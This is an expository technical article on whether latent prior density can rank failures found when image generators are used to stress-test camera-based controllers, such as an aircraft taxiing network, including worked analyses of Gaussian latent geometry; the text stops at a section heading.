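# Latent prior density as a plausibility score for failures of camera-based controllers

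## Camera-based controllers, image generators and the search for failures

An image generator is a neural network that turns a random vector into a synthetic picture. Latent prior density is the probability density of that vector under a chosen distribution, usually a Gaussian. Engineers use image generators to test controllers, the neural networks that turn camera images into steering or other commands for cars, aircraft and robots. A tester can search over the generator's input vectors for images that make a controller fail. The search may return many failures, some of them odd-looking, and the tester must decide which to examine first. Latent prior density could serve as a plausibility score for ranking them, and it is easy to compute because the tester chose the distribution. Whether a high density indicates a believable image, or a likely one, depends on the geometry of high-dimensional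 spaces and on how the generator transforms its input.

### A controller in closed loop

The running example is a neural network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft as it taxis. In *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) justify using a camera on the grounds that autonomous taxiing needs backup systems that do not depend on satellite navigation.

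Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer built a small controller for this task in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), and several later groups worked on the same problem. They used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to simulate a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 metres per second along a runway of Grant County International Airport. Once a second, a camera on the right wing takes a colour picture of 200 by 360 pixels. A program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels, averaging only the brightest pixels of each block. It then shifts the brightness so that the mean is always 0.5, which reduces the effect of the lighting. The network uses the resulting 128 numbers to estimate the crosstrack position y, which is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ,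 which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline.

A fixed rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle φ. In the version that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use, the rule is

φ = −0.74 y − 0.44 θ

with angles in degrees, and the aircraft then moves according to

y ← y + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

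where v is the speed (5 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt is the time step. The new position gives a new camera image, the image gives a new command, and so on. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. The controller fails when the aircraft strays more than 10 metres to either side and leaves the runway.

A wrong estimate on one image is not in itself a closed-loop failure. If the network's estimate of y is off by one metre and the time step is one second, the steering angle is off by 0.74 degrees, the heading changes by about as much, and the aircraft drifts about six centimetres sideways during the following second. If the next estimate is correct, the rule steers the aircraft back. An aircraft on the centreline leaves the runway only after a long run of errors that push it towards the edge. The effect of an error also depends on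 where it happens. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that the same error by a fast drone may be harmless in an empty hallway and disastrous beside a wall. In the taxiing problem, they found especially large errors when the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointing outward, where the image shows little of the runway.

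### Why a search over pixels fails

The taxiing controller looked safe in ordinary simulation. Julian and colleagues ran 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline. To find failures, a tester therefore has to look for images that the simulator does not produce by itself, most directly by altering pixels.

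There are too many possible images to check them all. Katz and colleagues prove properties of a controller by dividing each of its inputs into 128 intervals and checking every combination. A controller with two inputs, y and θ, has 16,384 combinations. Dividing 128 pixels the same way would give more than 10^269. Random sampling does not solve this problem. In one experiment, Julian and colleagues drew 5,000 random disturbances at every time step, changing no pixel by more than 3.5 per cent of the brightness range. They applied the disturbance that moved the network's output furthest, but the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

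The search succeeded only after a verification tool, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, narrowed the choices. For each image, the tool found the worst disturbance of a given size, so the search had to choose one number per step instead of 128. Under the same 3.5 per cent limit, the aircraft left the taxiway in 21 steps, first turning right and then sharply left. The successful disturbances darkened the taxiway's edge lines and worked best when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two of the line's painted dashes.

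This weakness is real, but the images that exposed it are ordinary runway pictures with faint, carefully computed noise. Julian and colleagues note that real taxiways have skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots. A skid mark changes many neighbouring pixels at once, and by large amounts. A tester could raise the limit on how much each pixel may change until it allows skid marks, but the search would then admit a vast number of arrays that no camera would record. The tester also cannot write down which arrays count as images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a car's network to recognise every image of a vehicle five metres ahead. No one can state that set of images mathematically, because it depends on the look of the vehicle, the weather and what else is on the road.

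### A generator in place of the camera

The missing definition comes from a generator, a trained network G that turns a latent code z, a vector of d random numbers, into an image. The useful kind for testing controllers is a conditional generator, which also takes the vehicle's state s and produces the image G(z, s). The state gives the aircraft's position and orientation, and the code represents everything else that affects the image. During training, engineers draw the codes from a fixed distribution called the latent prior. Its density at z, written p(z), is the probability per unit of volume around z.

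Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input turns the two into one network with few inputs. A program can then search all the images that the generator G produces for a vehicle five metres ahead, in place of all images with a vehicle at that distance. However, as Cai and colleagues state, safety under the generator does not guarantee safety in the world.

Katz and colleagues use a very small generator. They collected 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, with y sampled uniformly between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30 and 30 degrees, and reduced each image to 8 by 16 pixels. The code has two entries (d = 2), each drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The state omits the aircraft's distance along the runway, so they meant the code to capture what changes with that distance, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Together,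 the generator and controller take four inputs (y, θ and the two code entries) instead of 128 pixels. They could then prove that, for states well inside the runway with a small heading error, the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can make. They note that the same construction could be used to find failures.

Codes near the edge of the square often gave images with visible artefacts, so Katz and colleagues cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. Before the cut, the uniform prior had a density of 1/4 at every code, whether or not its image had artefacts, so a plausibility score based on that density could not rank any code above another. Ranking codes this way requires a non-uniform prior, such as a Gaussian.

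Verification tools need a simple network, so Katz and colleagues first trained a larger generator on the simulator images and then derived two small ones from it. They trained one mainly to copy the larger generator's images and used it for the proofs. They trained the other to produce images that a separate network could not distinguish from real ones. This second generator appeared to produce only images of the gaps between dashes, an example of mode collapse, a common fault in which a generator covers only a small part of its training data.

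The report on *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the example, in a benchmark built on the joined network with its two state variables and two latent variables. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object that a latent code has no physical meaning, so a verifier must allow it a wide range and ends up considering far more images than the camera would ever take. (They describe the code of Katz and colleagues as Gaussian, though it was uniform.) Their own model computes the image from the state alone, and on four test systems it gave bounds on the safety margin between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than a conditional generator did. This is a clear gain for a proof but a loss for a failure search, because each state then has exactly one image and no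 variable is left to represent a puddle or a worn line.

Most generators are much larger. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) uses StyleGAN2, whose original version turns a 512-entry code, typically Gaussian, into an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It looks for directions in one of the generator's internal spaces along which a classifier of handwritten digits gets steadily worse, and follows them until the classifier's confidence in the right digit falls to one half. These failures are on single images, whereas *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests a robot's control policy in closed loop, using a learned world model, a network that predicts the robot's next camera image from its actions. It checks whether the policy fails on the predicted images in the same way as in a reference simulator or on a physical robot.

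### Four families of generator

Image generators differ in how they turn a code into an image and in what density they assign to that image. The image density is easy to confuse with p(z), the prior density of the code. A tester can compute p(z) for any code from a standard prior, but often cannot compute the image density.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind that Katz and colleagues trained, consists of a generator and a discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. The two networks are trained against each other. The code usually has far fewer entries than the image has pixels, so the generated images lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel arrays. For a fixed state, the taxiing generator's images form a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, note that almost every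 real image then lies off the surface and gets a likelihood of zero. A GAN has no usable image density and no built-in way to find the code of a given photograph.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder maps each training image to a narrow distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code back into an image, to which the model adds a little Gaussian pixel noise. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior. The noise gives every pixel array some density, but computing it exactly requires integrating over all possible codes. This is intractable, so engineers compute a lower bound instead.

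Normalizing flows avoid the problem by using only invertible steps. Every image has exactly one code, and the image density can be computed exactly from p(z) and a correction for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space. Because the steps are invertible, a standard flow needs as many latent numbers as the image has pixel values, which is 128 for the small taxiing images and 216,000 for the original colour images.

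Diffusion models start from pure noise, in the basic form as large as the image, and remove it over many small steps. Whether they give an exact density depends on how they are run. The random sampler adds fresh noise along the way, so the starting vector does not determine the image, and *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) confirms that the sampler's density at a given image cannot be evaluated exactly. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced a deterministic version, the probability flow ODE (an ordinary differential equation), which ties each starting vector to one image and yields an exact density for any image. This difference explains why *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists diffusion models among those that offer only a bound or an approximation,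 while Duarte and colleagues count exact likelihoods among their advantages. With a trained network, the two versions do not define quite the same distribution, as *Score-based Generative Modeling in Latent Space* (2021) points out. That work also runs the diffusion on compressed codes from an autoencoder to save computation. The equation then gives the density of the code, but the density of the finished image is again unavailable.

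### Three questions behind "plausible"

A tester who calls a failure image plausible may mean that it looks real, that the scene could occur in operation, or that it occurs often. The taxiing example shows how much these meanings can differ.

A picture is realistic if the wing camera could have recorded it. The artefacts at the edge of the latent square fail this test, which a person or a program can apply using only the picture and some real images for comparison.

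Judging whether the scene could occur requires knowledge of the runway and of how the aircraft moves. In a closed-loop search the tester picks a new code for every image, and in Katz and colleagues' generator the code largely represents position along the runway. The aircraft moves 5 metres between images, so the dashes must pass in a fixed rhythm, which independently chosen codes do not follow. A search could place the aircraft in a gap between dashes at every step, where Julian and colleagues found the controller weakest, and so produce an impossible sequence of images that each look real. Conversely, a generator trained only on dry daylight images may have no code for a wet runway at dusk, even though that is an everyday sight.

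Frequency is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on data about operations that neither the image nor the generator contains. Katz and colleagues sampled positions uniformly across the whole width of the runway, which is right for a proof, but an aircraft under this controller spends most of its time near the centreline. Duarte and colleagues similarly warn that, in particle physics, the proportions of class labels in a training set need not match those in real data. Mode collapse can also distort how often a feature appears. The two small generators of Katz and colleagues shared one prior over codes and derive from the same simulator images, yet nearly every picture from one showed a gap between dashes and many from the other did not, so a tester could not have learned from the prior alone how common such pictures are.

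## How prior density is used to score a failure

Under a standard Gaussian prior, the d entries of a latent code z are independent, and each has the density (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−z_i²/2). Multiplying these d densities and taking the natural logarithm gives the plausibility score:

log p(z) = −‖z‖²/2 − (d/2) log 2π

Here ‖z‖ is the norm of the code, its distance from the origin. The second term is the same for every code, so the score depends only on the norm. The all-zero code scores highest, and codes at the same distance from the origin get the same score, whatever their images show. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) give an example of a code with two entries, where the density is about 0.0585 at (1, 1) and 0.0000196 at (3, 3), a ratio of nearly 3,000.

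A tester can use the score during the search, as a penalty. Suppose c(z) measures how far the controller is from failing, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft and the runway's edge. The search then minimises

c(z) + λ‖z‖²/2

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λz, so at every step it pulls the code straight back towards the origin, and pulls harder the further out the code is. If λ is too large, the search stays near the origin and may find no failure at all. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes a cleaner version, in which the search minimises c until it reaches a failure and from then on maximises the probability, but adds that a penalty may be easier to optimise in practice.

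The tester can also use prior density after the search, to sort the list of failing codes by log p(z). For single images from one generator, this is the same as sorting by norm, shortest first. If the tester also used the penalty during the search, it has already shaped the list by steering the search away from failures with long codes.

In closed loop, a failure takes a sequence of T images and so a sequence of codes. If the codes are independent, their scores add up:

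log p(z_1, …, z_T) = −(‖z_1‖² + … + ‖z_T‖²)/2 − (Td/2) log 2π

This sum does not include the vehicle's starting state, so two episodes with the same codes get the same score even if one begins with the aircraft pointing at the runway's edge and the other begins on the centreline.

### Adaptive stress testing

Testers ranked failures by probability before they had image generators. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for a system's most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that likelihood matters because a tester can almost always force some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any controller to avoid the crash. With a probability model of how other cars move, the tester can rank such a case low. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that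 the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing, to look for the most likely ways two or three simulated aircraft could nearly collide.

At each time step, the search chooses a disturbance a, which is any random influence on the system, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement. The tester supplies a density p(a) for the disturbances. If they are independent from one step to the next, the problem is to

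maximise p(a_0) × p(a_1) × … × p(a_{t−1}), subject to the system failing at step t.

Lee and colleagues contrast this with most earlier search methods, which look for the failure that violates the safety requirement by the widest margin.

Adaptive stress testing solves the problem by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which choices bring the highest total reward. In the version that Julian and colleagues use, the reward at each step is

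- 0 if the system has failed;
- log p(a) if the episode continues;
- −α − β × Dist if the episode ends without a failure.

Dist measures how far the system was from failing, and α and β are large numbers. Adding log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the failing episode with the highest total reward is the most likely one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) points out that even a very unlikely failure earns more than no failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) instead gives any episode that ends without a failure a final reward of minus infinity, which guarantees that every failure scores higher but removes any credit for a near miss.

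The method is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents it as a search for the most likely failure modes of ships' systems, and *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies it to noise in a truck's estimate of where a nearby vehicle is. In such cases p(a) describes something in the world, and engineers can check it against sensor records or weather data. The prior over latent codes has the same place in the formula, but it describes the distribution from which engineers drew the generator's random inputs during training and is not based on measurements of the runway.

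### Pixel noise on the taxiway

Julian and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to camera images. At each step, the search chooses only δ, the largest change the verification tool's disturbance makes to any pixel. They assign each disturbance the density of δ under a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

This formula gives larger disturbances a lower density, but it is a poor model of camera noise. If every pixel carried independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the largest of the 128 changes would exceed σ in almost every image, yet the formula's density is highest when the largest change is zero. The formula also gives the same density to the pattern that the tool computed as the worst and to any random pattern of the same size. This overstates the plausibility of the computed pattern, since random patterns were too weak to drive the aircraft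 off the runway.

The main search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible episodes in which each branch is a choice of δ. When it adds a branch, it simulates a random continuation to the end of the episode and uses the total reward as a first estimate of the branch's value. It then returns mostly to branches with high estimates, and sometimes to branches it has rarely tried.

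In the simplest experiments, the search chose at each step between the largest allowed disturbance that raised the network's output and the largest that lowered it. It found no failure with a limit of 2 or 2.7 per cent of the brightness range, but found one at 2.8 per cent. At 4 per cent, always pushing the output in the same direction was enough to drive the aircraft off the left side of the taxiway. With more options, including weaker disturbances, the search found longer episodes. In one 46-step episode, found with six options, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

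The scores of these longer episodes show that the search did not always find the most likely failure. At a limit of 3.5 per cent, the search with two options found a failure in 21 steps, with a log-likelihood of −147.9. The searches with three, four and six options started from the same point and could have found the same sequence, but they returned less likely failures, with scores of −215.9, −213.9 and −249.5. Deep Q-learning, a different learning method, reached −166.7 with six options. It took 24 to 36 hours instead of one to six, and it learned from many starting positions, so its score is not directly comparable.

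With two options, every disturbance in an episode has the same size, so every step receives the same penalty. The most likely failure is therefore the shortest one.

### Units and episode length

The four failures with two options differ in both size and length, so comparing them means weighing a few strong disturbances against many weak ones. The published log-likelihoods rank the shortest episode first. The table lists them beside two columns recalculated with the full Gaussian density formula.

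| Largest pixel change δ | Steps to failure | Published log-likelihood | Full density, brightness from 0 to 1 | Full density, brightness from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 | −150.2 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 | −145.4 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 | −167.6 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 | −108.4 |

A standard normal density, evaluated at δ/0.01, reproduces every published value in the table, so the standard deviation σ is 0.01. For δ = 0.040, one step contributes −4²/2 − 0.92 = −8.92, and 11 steps give −98.1. For δ = 0.028, one step contributes −2.8²/2 − 0.92 = −4.84, and 26 steps give −125.8. But the density of a Gaussian with that standard deviation also has a factor of 1/σ, which is 100 here, and the published values leave it out. Restoring it adds log 100, or 4.61, at every step. The 26-step episode gains 119.7 and the 11-step episode only 50.7, so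 the 26-step episode now scores higher. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead, σ becomes 2.55, the factor is less than one, and the 11-step episode scores higher again, even though the aircraft and the images are the same.

The densities of episodes with different lengths can't be compared directly because they have different units. The density of an 11-step episode is a probability per unit of brightness to the eleventh power, and that of a 26-step episode is a probability per unit to the twenty-sixth. To obtain probabilities, the tester must choose a tolerance w and calculate the probability that every disturbance falls within an interval of width w around its value. For small w, this means multiplying the density by w once for each step. The published values correspond roughly to w = σ, and a smaller tolerance would put the 11-step episode even further ahead. The published order is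 therefore defensible, but it depends on a tolerance that isn't shown in the score. Even with a stated tolerance, the result is only the probability of repeating one particular sequence, and a long episode may have many close variants that also end in failure.

Including the missing factor would also have changed the search. In units where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the full density exceeds one for any disturbance smaller than about 2.7 per cent, so its logarithm is positive. A search rewarded with log p(a) at every step would then score higher by using weak disturbances and delaying the failure for as long as possible.

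A standard Gaussian prior over latent codes has σ = 1, so σ drops out of its density. The density never exceeds one, and each frame adds −(d/2) log 2π to the score, where d is the number of latent dimensions, minus half the code's squared norm. The first term is −1.8 per frame for a generator with two latent dimensions and −470.5 for one with 512. The squared norm of a random code averages d, so an ordinary frame from the larger generator scores about −726, and ten score about −7,265. Sixteen frames that all use the all-zero code, which has the highest density, score −7,528. Ranking by density would therefore rank the ten ordinary frames as more plausible than the sixteen.

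Dropping the constant does not fix this, because an ordinary frame still lowers the total by d/2 on average. A tester could add d/2 for each frame so that random codes score zero on average, but then every frame whose code has a small norm raises the total, and longer episodes of such codes rank higher. Every choice of constant favours either short episodes or long ones, so scores are safe to compare only between episodes with the same number of frames.

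### A traffic model with latent codes

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) applies the score to latent codes. Its program, STRIVE, searches for traffic situations in which a self-driving car collides while following its planner, the software that chooses its path. STRIVE generates vehicle trajectories seen from above, not camera images, and assumes that the car perceives everything perfectly.

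STRIVE uses a conditional variational autoencoder trained on recorded traffic. Every vehicle has its own latent code, and the decoder turns the codes into six seconds of motion. The prior is Gaussian, but a network computes its mean and spread for each vehicle from the map and the previous two seconds of traffic. The same code can therefore be likely for one vehicle and unlikely for another, unlike in a typical image generator, where the prior is fixed.

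The search starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the codes of all the other vehicles together by gradient descent. It minimises the sum of the distance between the planner's car and the vehicles that might hit it, the negative log-likelihood −log p(z) of the codes, the distance of the codes from their starting values, and a penalty for the other vehicles hitting each other or leaving the road. Rempe and colleagues found that a strong likelihood term made collisions hard to produce, because the training data contained none, so they reduce its weight almost to zero for whichever vehicle is closest to hitting the planner's car. As a result, the search constrains plausibility least for the vehicle that causes the failure. This conflict between likelihood and failure may be milder for a camera-based controller, which can fail on an ordinary image, but it arises whenever the failure requires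 something missing from the training data.

STRIVE was tested on two planners. The first replayed the car's recorded path and could not react, and STRIVE caused a collision in 43.7 per cent of the scenes it tried. The second followed fixed rules and replanned five times a second. It collided in 27.4 per cent of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2 per cent of the same scenes before alteration. A further optimisation searched each scene for a safe path, to discard crashes that no planner could have avoided. It found a safe path in 82.4 per cent of the first planner's collisions and 86.8 per cent of the second's.

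Rempe and colleagues also used the negative log-likelihood to measure realism, with lower values meaning more plausible. They compared STRIVE with a baseline that has no learned traffic model and changes one chosen vehicle's acceleration through the bicycle model, a simple physical description of how a car moves. They fitted latent codes to the baseline's trajectories and obtained a negative log-likelihood of 962.9 for the colliding vehicle, compared with 323.4 for STRIVE.

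This comparison is partly circular, since STRIVE's trajectories come from the same model that scores them and its search includes the same likelihood term. STRIVE also does better on more independent measurements. The colliding vehicle's average acceleration was 0.98 metres per second squared in STRIVE and 2.00 in the baseline. It left the drivable area in 10.8 per cent of cases in STRIVE and 16.5 per cent in the baseline, and its distance from the nearest recorded trajectory was 0.72 metres in STRIVE and 0.97 in the baseline. These results support the traffic model as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of the likelihood term. The decoder uses the bicycle model, so it produces physically possible motion even from an unlikely code.

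### Searching the codes of images

For images, most tests of this kind use autoencoders. As *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes, a tester can encode an existing image, change the resulting code a little and decode it into a new test image. Byun and colleagues instead search the latent space directly, with a term for "sample plausibility" that comes close to a prior density score. They tested networks that classify small grey pictures: handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and items of clothing from Fashion MNIST. Their search maximised a weighted sum of the classifier's uncertainty and the plausibility term

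exp(−z_1²) + exp(−z_2²) + … + exp(−z_d²)

Like the log density, this term is highest at the origin, but it adds the contributions of the entries, while the density multiplies them. With the 32 entries they used, moving one entry from 0 to 5 lowers the sum from 32 to about 31 but lowers the density by a factor of about 270,000. A search can therefore accept a few extreme entries with only a small drop in the sum, which would not be possible with the true density.

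Byun and colleagues generated 1,000 failures for each dataset with this search and another 1,000 by drawing codes at random from the prior. People then discarded images that were unrealistic or wrongly labelled. On MNIST, 310 of the failures from the search were valid, compared with 663 from random sampling. On Fashion MNIST, 542 from the search and 687 from random sampling were valid. The search needed far fewer images to reach 1,000 failures on MNIST (3,324 instead of 300,256), but it took about three times as long because estimating uncertainty is slow. Byun and colleagues attribute the invalid images to the search's pursuit of uncertainty. The plausibility term did not prevent them, and it is unclear how much the term helped because the search was not also run without it.

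The researchers also tried runway images for an aircraft taxiing task, in which a network sorted the aircraft's position into five classes from far left to far right. They left this task out of the failure tests because their generators could not reliably produce realistic runway images.

The score's main advantage is that it is easy to compute and use. Computing log p(z) takes d multiplications, its gradient is exact, and the tester needs no reference images, additional network or human judges. Used as a penalty, the score also discourages the optimiser from pushing a code to many times the length of those the generator received in training, where nothing in training constrained the image. Staying near the codes used in training seems to help. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* searches the latent space of an autoencoder for test images and reports that this space agrees well with what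 people consider realistic.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured the effect of pulling codes inward. They used StyleGAN2, which first converts z into an intermediate code w, and replaced each w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average intermediate code and ψ is at most one. In one set of tests, people judged up to 25 boundary images per setting, images that the classifier had just begun to misclassify. On MNIST they accepted 44 per cent with no pull, 80 per cent at ψ = 0.6 and 68 per cent at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 52, 68 and 64 per cent. On Fashion MNIST they accepted at least 92 per cent at every fixed value of ψ, so there was little to improve. With 25 images per setting, the gain on MNIST from no pull to ψ = 0.6 is probably real, but the drop at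 0.5 could be chance. The images also became less varied as ψ fell. This is evidence for moderation in a search more than for the density score, since the intermediate codes do not follow a Gaussian and nobody ranked the failures by log p(z).

Little work from 2025 and 2026 scores failure images by prior density. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) searches around chosen anchors in a space of discrete codes, where a Gaussian density does not apply. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) generates test images by controlling a diffusion model.

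Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025), set fixed limits on the codes instead of scoring them. They tested a classifier of German traffic signs with an autoencoder whose codes have 16 entries. They drew each entry uniformly between −s and s, then let a gradient search change it by at most ε. Without the search, the failure rate rose from zero at s = 0 to 7.9 per cent at s = 1 and 32.8 per cent at s = 2. Part of that rise may come from unrealistic images, which Speth and colleagues note can result from codes far from the origin. But when the search started from the code of zeros and changed each entry by at most 0.5, it still made the classifier fail in 65 per cent of cases. No code in that region has a norm above 2, while codes drawn at random from the prior have a norm of about 4, so all of these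 failures would score as more plausible than a typical random code.

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, use the same Gaussian prior to search for rare images. They choose codes with unusual norms, for instance outside the range that holds 99.99 per cent of random codes, and report finding 111 times as many faults among rare inputs as the autoencoder search of *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*. They count codes as rare if they are much longer than usual, which have a low density, but also if they are much shorter than usual, even though these have the highest density.

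## Where Gaussian latent codes lie

A random code from a Gaussian prior with many entries is almost never close to the origin, although the density is highest there. Similarly, if a coin lands heads three times in four, the most likely sequence of 16 tosses is 16 heads, with a probability of about 1 per cent. Any particular sequence of 12 heads and 4 tails is about 80 times less likely, but there are 1,820 such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly 12 heads is about 22.5 per cent. The origin of the latent space corresponds to the sequence of 16 heads. Codes farther from the origin have a lower density, but they occupy a far larger volume.

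### Density times volume

At distance r from the origin, the density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it falls as r grows. The codes between r and r + Δr fill a thin shell, and the shell's volume is its surface area times its thickness. In two dimensions the shell is a ring, with a length proportional to r. In three dimensions it is a hollow ball, with an area proportional to r². In d dimensions the area is proportional to r^(d−1). *Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) sets this area against the density to explain why a high-dimensional Gaussian lies almost entirely in one thin shell. The probability that a random code has norm r is proportional to the product of the two:

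f(r) ∝ r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2)

The length r of a standard Gaussian code with d entries follows the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. The log density of r is (d−1) log r − r²/2 plus a constant. Its slope, (d−1)/r − r, is zero at r = √(d−1), where the density of r peaks. Below the peak, volume grows with r faster than the Gaussian density of the code falls, and above it the Gaussian density falls faster. The peak is at zero for one entry, as in the bell curve, and at 22.6 for 512 entries.

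The derivative of the slope, −(d−1)/r² − 1, determines the width of the peak. At the peak it equals −2, whatever the value of d. The logarithm of a Gaussian density with variance s² has a second derivative of −1/s², so near its peak the norm behaves like a Gaussian variable with variance 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The shell's radius therefore grows with d but its thickness does not, as *SunBURST* (2026) also states.

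### The length of a random code

The same result follows from the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared entries z_i². Each z_i has mean 0 and variance 1, so z_i² has mean 1. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable has mean 3, so z_i² has variance 3 − 1² = 2. The d entries are independent, so the squared norm has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 512, its mean is 512 and its standard deviation is 32. Near √d, a small change in the squared norm changes the norm by about 1/(2√d) times as much, so the standard deviation of the norm is about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71.

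Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, use the central limit theorem to extend the argument to other priors with independent entries. If z_i² has mean μ and variance σ², the norm is approximately Gaussian with mean √(dμ) and variance σ²/(4μ). For entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the variance is 1/15. With 512 such entries, the norm has a mean of about 13.1 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so codes near the origin almost never occur. The uniform prior has the same density at every code, so this shell results from volume alone.

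Two published statements about the variance of the norm are wrong. Leśniak and colleagues give it as 1, though their own formula gives 1/2. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, state that it tends to zero as d grows. It tends to 1/2, and only the standard deviation relative to the norm tends to zero. This ratio is about 3 per cent for codes with 512 entries and about half a per cent for those of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, which have 16,384. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, point out that nearly all codes used to train such a model therefore have a norm close to 128.

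A typical code gets its norm from many moderate entries. *Bayesian inference* (2024) describes a simulation of 100,000 Gaussian vectors with 30 entries each. The typical norm is about 5.5, and no entry in the sample came near that value.

The thin shell depends on the entries being independent and having equal variance. If a Gaussian prior has a different centre or spread, as in STRIVE's traffic model, the tester has to measure distance from the prior's mean in units of its standard deviations, and the shell becomes an ellipsoid in the original coordinates. Dependence between entries widens the shell unless the tester corrects for it. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) treated the answers of 6,811 people to 58 survey questions as vectors. The vectors' average length grew nearly as √d as the number of questions, d, increased, but correlations between answers made individual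 lengths vary widely.

### From two entries to 512

The all-zero code has a log density d/2 higher than a code of norm √d. For d = 512, the difference is 256. The log densities of random codes then have a standard deviation of √(d/2) = 16, so the all-zero code's log density is 16 standard deviations above their average.

Random sampling will almost never produce a code much shorter than typical, even one that is not near the origin. With d = 512 entries, a code of half the typical norm has a squared norm of 128 instead of 512, so its log density is 192 units higher and its density is e^192 times that of a typical code. To bound the probability of drawing a code that short or shorter, compare the ball of radius √d/2 with the ball of radius √d. Halving every code in the larger ball gives the smaller one and divides the volume by 2^512, or about e^355. It also raises each code's density by a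 factor of at most e^192. The smaller ball's probability is therefore at most e^192/e^355 = e^−163 times that of the larger one. The actual probability of drawing a code in the smaller ball is about e^−166, or 6 × 10^−73.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026), which searches for failures in the predictions of video world models, uses a general inequality for the squared norm that gives a looser bound of e^−72 here. Under either bound, such a code would practically never be drawn.

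With two entries, halving the norm from √2 multiplies the density by only about 2.1 and divides the area by 4. The chance that the norm is below √2/2 is 1 − e^−0.25, about 22 per cent. The table gives the same quantities for several sizes of code. Speth and colleagues' traffic-sign autoencoder has 16 latent entries, Byun and colleagues used 32, BigGAN (a GAN that generates photographs of everyday objects) has 128, and the original StyleGAN has 512.

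| Entries d | Typical norm √d | Log density of the origin above a typical code | Standard deviation of log density among random codes | Chance of a norm below √d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 22% |
| 16 | 4.0 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.11% |
| 32 | 5.7 | 16 | 4 | 0.0005% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 64 | 8 | 1.4 × 10^−19 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 256 | 16 | 6 × 10^−73 |

Speth and colleagues found high-scoring failures whose 16 latent entries all lie within 0.5 of zero. A random code falls in that region only about once in 4.7 million draws, so even 16 entries are enough to affect how a tester should read a result.

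### The typical set

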